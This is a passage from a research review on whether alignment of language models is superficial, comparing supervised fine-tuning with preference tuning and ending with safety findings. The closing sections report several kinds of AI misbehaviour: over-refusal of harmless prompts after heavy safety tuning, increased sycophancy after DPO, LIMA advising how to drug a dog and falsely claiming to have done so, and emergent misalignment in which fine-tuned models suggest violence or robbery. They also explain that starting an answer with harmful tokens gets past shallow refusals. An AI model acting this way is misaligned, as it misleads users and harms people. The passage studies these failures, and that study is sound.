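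Finding those numbers on GSM8K took three passes through about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, or roughly 90,000 attempts in all. The model had also already been through its developers' full post-training as an assistant. Twenty-six bytes is a fair measure of what this last stage added to the weights, but a poor guide to the total training the ability needed.

The training method also mattered. Training the same 13 numbers with supervised fine-tuning brought the model to only 83%, and training 120 numbers brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, each attempt provides at most one bit of useful information, and irrelevant details tend to cancel out over many attempts. A small weight update can hold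 this useful information but not every detail of the demonstrations.

### Eliciting and teaching

There doesn't yet seem to be a published reply to Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Other researchers have developed a different measure, for the related question of whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, also begin by compressing the training examples with the model as it learns. They then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

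$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

In this formula, $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode response $y_i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode a new response. The excess description length (EDL) is meant to measure what the model has learned that also applies to new examples.

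Suppose a thousand responses take 1,400 bits each to encode during training, and the finished model would need 1,350 bits for each new one. A program that stores the responses needs 1.4 million bits, but the EDL is 50,000 bits. The other 1.35 million bits describe wording that the model still can't predict. If the responses were random, the EDL would be about zero regardless of the file's length.

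According to Donoway and colleagues, a few examples can be enough for elicitation because they show the model which of its abilities to use. A correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example may show which one the user wants. A model that couldn't add would have to learn much more. Donoway and colleagues also expect a model to learn an answer's format faster than the ability behind it, and they recommend scoring only the answer itself to keep the two separate. Scoring this way restores LIMA's distinction between format and capability, which task complexity leaves out. However, the paper's examples are simplified mathematical models, and real training may not separate format from capability as clearly.

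*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments that support the theory. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably, and sometimes took only a few bits from one example. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

EDL could be misleading for LIMA in particular, because LIMA's perplexity on held-out text rose even as its answers improved. Rising perplexity means a higher $L_{\text{test}}$, so LIMA's EDL could be close to zero or even negative, as if the model had learned nothing useful. Task complexity avoids this problem because it scores the answers the adapted model gives.

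### What is left of LIMA's claim

To test in bits whether ability comes almost entirely from pretraining, one would have to compare the complexity of a task with and without the model:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define this as the information that the model contains about the task, but they don't estimate it, because finding the shortest program that works without a pretrained model is too difficult. Their formal hypothesis applies to complex tasks, and they assume without proof that the tasks they test are complex, which is plausible for translation and school mathematics. The experiments show that short programs work once a pretrained model is available, but they don't measure how much longer the programs would have to be without one.

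LIMA also proposed that alignment teaches a model which formats to use. Under the formal definition, adaptation is superficial if it takes little information, whatever it changes. A short prompt that more than doubles a model's mathematics score by getting it to reason through problems therefore counts in favour of the hypothesis, even though it changes many answers from wrong to right. The formal claim is clearer and better supported, but it gives up the idea that alignment is mostly about style.

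The formal hypothesis is also hard to refute. It requires only that many suitable tasks exist, so a task that needs a very long program doesn't count against it, and there is no agreed limit on what counts as short. The curves are more useful than the hypothesis because they give specific results that other researchers can improve on. For example, someone could move the curve by getting Olmo3-32B to 90% on GSM8K with a kilobyte.

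None of the tasks measures whether an answer would help someone, which is what LIMA's human judges were asked. The researchers chose IFEval partly to avoid relying on human or model judges. An answer can follow its rules, such as writing only in lowercase or leaving out commas, without being any good. Even starting from random weights, the researchers got Olmo3-7B to 26.6% on IFEval, compared with 1.1% on GSM8K. In principle, one could use human ratings as the scoring function and then place LIMA's thousand examples on a curve next to a prompt such as URIAL.

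The tasks don't measure safety either. The researchers suggest using the framework to judge the risk of releasing a model's weights, by estimating how much easier the weights make a dangerous task. If the weights contain little information about the task, releasing them adds little danger. But that calculation requires the task's complexity without the model, which nobody knows how to estimate well. Upper bounds also can't show that a dangerous ability is hard to reach. A short program that brings out the ability proves it is easy to reach, but failing to find one may only mean that the search missed it.

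## Supervised examples compared with preference tuning

LIMA's training set contains only answers for the model to imitate. Preference tuning also uses worse answers, so a model can learn which of its behaviors to avoid. Zhou and colleagues did not use preference tuning on LIMA, and the preference-tuned products they compared it with were built on different base models. Studies that train the same base model with supervised examples alone and with preference tuning added better show what preference tuning contributes.

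### What each kind of data can teach

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish a response that is nearly as good as the demonstration from a terrible one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the successor to LLaMA, describes two more limits. Annotators differ in how well they write, so a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers as well as their best. Its performance is also capped by what the best annotators can write. Comparisons don't have that cap, because people can judge answers that are better than any they could write themselves.

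In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a coding assistant, which has to know common programming mistakes to correct them but shouldn't make them as often as the programmers in its training data did. They describe preference learning as selecting the desired responses from the model's "very wide knowledge and abilities". This is close to the LIMA team's idea that alignment selects a subdistribution, but Rafailov and colleagues use the idea to argue for preference tuning.

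In RLHF, the model $\pi$ learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model is from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards unusual answers on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

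The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's probability is the right-hand side divided by its total over all answers, $Z(x)$, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r}$ | New probability |
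|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.05 |

B becomes the most likely answer. A and C both lose probability, but C loses a much larger fraction of its probability, so A goes from 2.5 to nearly seven times as likely as C. A demonstration of B would not have trained the model to treat A and C differently. A smaller $\beta$ makes the change more extreme, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the model would give B more than 99.9% of the time.

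The formula only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis but does not establish it, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. With $\beta = 0.05$, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than another needs a reward only about 0.7 higher to become equally likely ($0.05 \times \ln 10^6 \approx 0.69$). If training makes the model usually give an answer it would practically never have written before, that is hard to distinguish from teaching. In practice, though, the model has to produce such an answer during training before a reward can reinforce it.

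DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard assumption about judges, which is that they prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In the example, judges would prefer B to A about 73% of the time and B to C about 88% of the time. Solving the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting that into the judges' probability makes $Z(x)$ cancel, and the loss for one pair is

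$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. In the example, the new probabilities of B and C make the expression inside $\sigma$, which is the difference between their rewards, equal to 2. The loss depends only on that difference, so it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF.

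### InstructGPT with and without comparisons

InstructGPT provides the most direct test, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 both ways and had people compare the results. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points). People who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it.

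The supervised model was a fair baseline. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 epochs and chose which saved version to keep by the reward model's scores, so it even benefited from the preference data. Its loss on held-out text began to rise after one epoch, but people preferred versions trained for longer, just as LIMA's answers improved while its perplexity got worse.

However, InstructGPT had more data as well as a different kind, since the rankings and the reinforcement learning each used more prompts than the demonstrations did. The result shows that adding rankings to the demonstrations helped a lot, but the researchers didn't test whether writing more demonstrations would have been a better use of labellers' time.

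The same study supports LIMA's view of demonstrations. GPT-3 models trained on about a million examples from FLAN or T0 won less than 30% of comparisons with the supervised model, which had learned from 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues think the two public sets poorly matched what people wanted. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A well-matched set could therefore be far smaller than the usual ones, though preference tuning could still improve the model a great deal.

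Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, and French-to-English translation. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text, and labellers liked the model as much as before. The drop in reading comprehension suggests that preference tuning affects more than the tone of an answer.

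### Llama 2's change of plan

Meta published *Llama 2* in July 2023, two months after LIMA. The Llama 2 team started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and poor in quality. They set aside millions of those examples, trained on a few thousand of their own, and got notably better results. The report describes LIMA's findings as similar in spirit. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, which was few for the time but 27 times as many as LIMA used.

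The Llama 2 team stopped collecting demonstrations after checking 180 examples by hand. The supervised model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written, so more written answers would probably have taught it little. The team moved the annotators' effort to comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every demonstration. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better the chosen one was.

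The team collected comparisons in weekly batches. As the assistant improved, it wrote answers unlike those the reward model had learned to score, so they kept collecting judgements on its latest versions. They ran five rounds of RLHF, and according to their own reward models, the assistant overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third. Those reward models might be biased towards the assistant they had trained, but GPT-4 also chose the latest version over ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. When the team stopped, additional comparisons were still improving the reward models' accuracy.

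The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. The team dealt with such losses by adding the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data.

Llama 2 agrees with LIMA that a modest number of good demonstrations can beat millions of mediocre ones, but its team clearly didn't consider demonstrations enough. The team didn't put equal effort into demonstrations and preference data, so this is evidence of what experienced developers found useful more than a controlled comparison. To give the model a sense of time, they also collected 1,000 demonstrations about dates, such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. In a few dozen manual tests, the model seemed to organise its knowledge by date very well. If one such behaviour plausibly takes a thousand examples, the same number seems rather low for a whole assistant.

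### Unfamiliar prompts and varied answers

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used LLaMA 7B to study how each stage of training affects performance on unfamiliar inputs. They trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. They also tested existing supervised and RLHF instruction-following models on new instructions of the kind used in training, on AlpacaEval, and on requests that combined several steps. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer.

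RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its advantage was greatest on the inputs least like the training data. But its answers to the same prompt were much less varied when researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, meaning and logical content. Answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, but the effect was smaller.

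The formula for the optimum predicts this loss of variety. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the range of answers in its data, whereas RLHF shifts probability towards whatever scores best. Kirk and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which in the three-answer example would make the model choose B practically every time. (Real reward models use different scales, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.)

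In their instruction-following experiment, the supervised model had learned to imitate text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned with RLHF, so the demonstrations it learned from carried some of the effects of preference tuning. The summarisation experiment avoids this problem because people wrote its example summaries, as they did most of LIMA's answers.

Some loss of variety is desirable, since a model should give the same answer each time it is asked for a country's capital. The Llama 2 team sampled 25 answers to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts and found that RLHF made the answers to factual prompts more alike, while those to creative prompts stayed varied. Supervised tuning also affects variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete answers, and reports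 that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

LIMA's human study couldn't have measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, because its judges saw only one answer per system for each prompt. A preference study of that kind favours a model that always gives its best answer, even if someone who asks for 20 story ideas gets the same idea 20 times.

### Three stages in the open recipes

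Open post-training recipes now often have three stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies two such recipes, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Each starts with supervised fine-tuning, continues with DPO and ends with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a response obeys a stated constraint. This last stage isn't preference tuning, because the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer.

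*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that this last stage improved the 8-billion-parameter DPO model on GSM8K, IFEval and MATH, a set of competition problems. The team chose the final version by its MATH and IFEval scores, which may overstate the gains on those two tests.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after each training stage for Olmo 3 Think 7B, a reasoning model. Training used 2.27 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, 200,000 pairs for DPO and roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the scores and an unweighted average of all 17 reported.

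| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
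| Average of 17 measures | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

The two later stages improved different things. DPO produced most of the gain in chat and nearly all of the gain in programming, but the IFEval score fell slightly. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval by 12 points and hardly changed the chat score. Scores on the knowledge tests changed by only about three points over both stages, which fits the LIMA team's view that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. The division between the stages isn't exact, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also used a language model to judge responses to tasks without checkable answers, such as general chat.

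Its DPO stage is also unusual because it didn't use anyone's preferences. For each prompt, the researchers labeled an answer from Qwen3-32B as better and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as worse, without asking a judge to compare them. Both answers came from other models, whereas InstructGPT and Llama 2 were trained on comparisons of their own answers.

The team had first tried further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's answers, which made Olmo 3 worse. Pairing Qwen3-32B's answers with worse ones produced a useful training signal. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the difference between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. If the model already writes about as well as the example, copying it teaches little and may replace good behavior with behavior that is different but no better. The contrast with a poor answer still shows which way to improve. This is good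 evidence that comparisons can teach a model something that demonstrations no longer can, and here they improved mathematics and programming as well as chat.

More comparisons weren't always better. The researchers tuned the number of pairs and found they had to stop early to get good results. Their tests of supervised data, on an earlier Olmo model, also show why the total number of examples can be a misleading measure. They added up to 100,000 examples of following precise instructions to a mixture of 100,000 reasoning examples. The IFEval score rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while one programming score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. LIMA likewise needed examples of dialogue to hold a conversation reliably, though 30 were enough.

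Preference comparisons can teach a model unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement* found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user when it shouldn't) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model produced a lower rate than training only on pairs that matched a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. Always choosing the stronger model's answer may therefore reward its bad habits along with its better reasoning.

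### Whether supervised training only memorises

The best-known slogan in this debate, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", comes from Chu and colleagues in 2025. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that they trained models on the card game Points24 and on navigation, and found that supervised fine-tuning steadily lowered performance on tests unlike the training data. If that were generally true, LIMA's approach would have a serious weakness, since users constantly make requests that a thousand examples don't cover. But these experiments used problems with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a chat assistant needs training on people's preferences.

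Later work suggests that whether the slogan holds depends heavily on how researchers do the supervised training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and didn't train on long chains of thought, and that another influential study trained only briefly. Many comparisons also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is different from whether it learns a new one that transfers.

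In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind URIAL, blame much of the failure on fixed prompts. If every training prompt for a card game includes the rule that a king counts as 10, a model can learn to use 10 without reading the rule, and will then go wrong when a test prompt changes the value to 13. When the researchers varied the prompts during training, the models adapted to new instructions without getting worse at the original task. When the examples also included worked reasoning, the models handled harder problems too, and matched or beat the reinforcement-learning models on the group's benchmarks.

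The amount of training data also affects the comparison. A model in reinforcement learning makes many attempts at each problem, so comparing it with one trained on a modest set of demonstrations is hardly fair. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same number of correct attempts to learn from, and supervised fine-tuning generalised much better than before. When they matched the total number of attempts instead, supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and a careful mixture of data sources improved it further. They used only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, so the result may not hold for base models with less instruction data in their pretraining.

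Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can generalise. They support LIMA's emphasis on varied prompts but not its small number of examples, because Hou and colleagues closed the gap by using far more data for supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The survey cites work in which supervised fine-tuning made the later reinforcement learning less effective, and other work in which several ways of combining the two did worse than reinforcement learning alone. It also reports that bugs in a training framework explained some apparent advantages of other methods over the usual sequence. Once researchers fixed the bugs, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best. Stopping the supervised stage early seems to provide a better starting point, so light training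 on demonstrations may be the right preparation even if it isn't enough alone.

### Elicitation with millions of examples

Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, roughly accepts the LIMA team's view of pretraining but rejects their view of post-training. In his 2025 Interconnects essay, he treats post-training as elicitation, but as more than a change of tone. Olmo 3's recipe fits this view, since it uses over two million demonstrations followed by two more stages that improved the model further.

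Pretraining still takes more resources than post-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, base-model training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. These are calendar days on a shared cluster, not a measure of computation, but they suggest that post-training takes a larger share than the 2% OpenAI gave for InstructGPT. That share may be growing. For Olmo 3.1, the team extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 and stopped because they ran out of computing capacity, although the model was still improving.

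As with Qwen2.5, the base model's contribution is hard to assess, because Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in a later stage of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training.

LIMA's claim about the relative importance of reinforcement learning is weaker than its claim about knowledge. Preference tuning greatly improved InstructGPT after training on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, and it improved Olmo 3 after 2.27 million examples, so it doesn't seem to help only by making up for a lack of demonstrations. Both results are compatible with elicitation, since the optimal model under the RLHF objective reweights what the starting model could already write. But if a thousand demonstrations were enough to bring out nearly everything useful in a base model, later training stages should have added little.

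There doesn't seem to be a published study that applies preference tuning to a model first trained on LIMA's examples, though one may exist. Such a study would be the natural way to test how much preference tuning adds to those examples. Researchers could sample pairs of answers from the LIMA-trained model, have people compare them, and train one copy of the model on the comparisons with DPO. They could train a second copy on new demonstrations that took the annotators the same amount of time. If people then preferred the first copy's answers to new prompts, the advantage would come from the comparisons and not from a better base model or more human effort.

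## Safety and reliability after training on small sets

Human votes on pairs of answers are weak evidence of how often a model does something harmful. Zhou and colleagues examined this separately in one small test.

### Thirty sensitive prompts

Thirty of LIMA's 300 test prompts were potentially sensitive. Zhou and colleagues judged 24 of LIMA's 30 answers to them (80%) safe. Ten of these prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA answered only six of those safely, so it answered 18 of the other 20 safely.

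LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address. It did worse when the user only implied the harm. In one prompt, a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what would look natural. LIMA recommended a medicine, explained how to give it, and claimed to have done this to dogs itself. The team had removed first-person answers from the Stack Exchange data, so LIMA may have learned to write this way in pretraining.

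The test used only 30 prompts, ten of them malicious, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the share of safe answers runs from 63% to 90% for all the prompts and from 31% to 83% for the malicious ones. The test also can't show the effect of the 13 refusal examples in the training set, because the team reports no version of LIMA trained without them.

The team also didn't give any other system this test. The 30 prompts were part of the main test set, so the team already had five other systems' answers to them and would have needed only 150 more judgements to make a comparison. The forum critic who objected to how the team counted ties also complained about the lack of a comparison. A system can pass its developers' own tests and still have weaknesses that others would find, and the LIMA team had chosen most of the test prompts. Without results for other models, 80% might mean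 that LIMA was fairly safe or that the prompts were easy.

### Average quality and rare failures

The critic also gave an example of how a preference study can rank the worse assistant first. Suppose chatbot A abuses the user in one answer out of ten, and people never prefer those answers to chatbot B's. If they prefer A's other answers 60% of the time, A still wins 54% of all comparisons.

One critic argues that developers created RLHF to make illegal, abusive, false or deceptive answers less likely, so the preference votes comparing LIMA with DaVinci003 did not measure what RLHF was meant to achieve. This is only partly right, because InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training.

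One reader replied that the superficial alignment hypothesis is not a guarantee that a model will always behave well. The critic answered that the corollary is about tuning a model "sufficiently", that the word is never defined, and that the team might consider 80% sufficient. The reader is right about the hypothesis, which concerns where a model's abilities come from. A model could get all its knowledge from pretraining and still be unsafe, so evidence for the hypothesis isn't evidence that a thousand examples make a model safe.

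Another reader pointed out that "99.7% aligned" could mean that 99.7% of answers are good, which leaves 3,000 bad answers in every million. It could also mean 99.7% confidence that the model will never give a dangerous answer, no matter who asks or how hard they try to get one.

Even the first kind of claim takes a lot of testing. If each answer fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough clean answers that a 1% failure rate would produce such a run at most 5% of the time:

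$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That takes 299 answers without a failure. The number grows roughly tenfold each time the limit becomes ten times stricter.

| Failure rate to rule out | Answers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% requires 299 answers if none are unsafe, and 473 if one is. If LIMA had answered all 30 sensitive prompts safely, a failure rate as high as 9.5% would still have been plausible.

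The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, but someone who wants a dangerous answer doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in ten million reliably produces such an answer. A random test will almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users will almost never encounter it, but a person who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. Developers can ask skilled people to search for such prompts, but a failed search may reflect the limits of the searchers' skill as well as the safety of the model.

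### A few hundred safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of refusal examples by varying their number. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on each mixture. The safety examples were based on questions from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals, which the researchers checked.

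When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples began to reduce the harmfulness of its answers, as rated by a model trained on human scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks changed by no more than 0.6 points, so the models didn't seem to become less capable.

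With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones only in their wording, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Adding examples of the missing behaviour simply helped with LIMA's dialogues, but safety is a different problem because a refusal, unlike a polite tone, suits only some requests, and the model has to tell apart requests that look alike.

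The phrasing of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained on questions, such as how to break into a house, responded less safely to instructions than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the claim when told to. The models seem to have learned when to refuse partly from the form of a request, and a small training set can easily include too few forms.

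Most of these results come from automatic graders, and the harmfulness grader rated some harmless answers as harmful. But two of the researchers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and also found safer answers to malicious instructions and more needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected experts to find ways around the training.

The experiment supports the less-is-more claim for average safety, since a few hundred examples improved it a lot. LIMA's 13 safety examples made up 1.3% of its data, a larger share than the 0.5% in Bianchi and colleagues' smallest addition, but 13 examples can illustrate only a few kinds of harm.

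### How far into an answer safety training reaches

Lin and colleagues counted "cannot" as a stylistic word in their token comparison. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined how much of a model's safety depends on refusal openings. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

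The base models could therefore already complete a refusal, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. A developer can achieve most of the reduction in harmfulness score just by changing how answers begin.

To find out whether safety training does more than that, Qi and colleagues paired each harmful instruction $x$ with a harmful answer $y$ from another model. They gave the chat model and its base model the same instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, then compared their predictions for token $k$:

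$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Lin and colleagues' comparison used the model's own answers, whereas harmful answers test the tuned model in situations it normally avoids.

The chat model differed greatly from the base model in the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. This is easy to miss in an ordinary safety test. If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, unchanged at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer drops from 40% to 0.08%.

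Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training leaves this gap. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes the beginning of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises what would come next.

To fix this, they wrote the missing examples. They took 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. Switching to a refusal mid-sentence makes the text incoherent, but it teaches the model to recover. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, the researchers also trained it on its own earlier answers to harmless Alpaca instructions.

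After this training, the chat model continued to differ from the base model much further into harmful answers. When an answer already began with five harmful tokens, the original chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. After 40 harmful tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning can undo safety training, and their remedy only partly prevents this.

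Meta trained Llama-2-Chat on tens of thousands of demonstrations and over a million comparisons, so too little data can't be the main reason for the shallow training. The 256 examples helped because they covered a situation that Meta's data had left out. Qi and colleagues started from a finished assistant, so their result doesn't show that 256 examples can make a base model safe.

Preference tuning can also affect safety beyond the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO on average.

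### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

A small set can also make a model worse in areas the examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions about other subjects, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

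OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind. They asked the models 44 questions from Betley and colleagues and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

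Only the sets of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and all of them did. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Training on wrong answers had much the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so the misalignment isn't just a loss of safety training.

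The correct answers are an important control because they respond to the same questions in the same kind of format, so the harm must come from what the answers contain. Two similar-looking sets produced models that behave very differently, which is strong evidence against the claim that alignment teaches only style and format. The result is less of a problem for the idea that tuning selects among behaviours learned in pretraining.

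Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives 26.8% for a model trained on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports, on 168 prompts outside each training subject. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in this field, reports much lower rates after training on data with no malicious content. The rate was 5.88% for unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for scatological preferences. An earlier study had reported 4.01% for insecure code. Rates this low are hard to interpret without the same model's rate before training.

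Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such figures depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. They therefore tested eight open models and thirteen datasets with one procedure, over 3,202 test items. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways.

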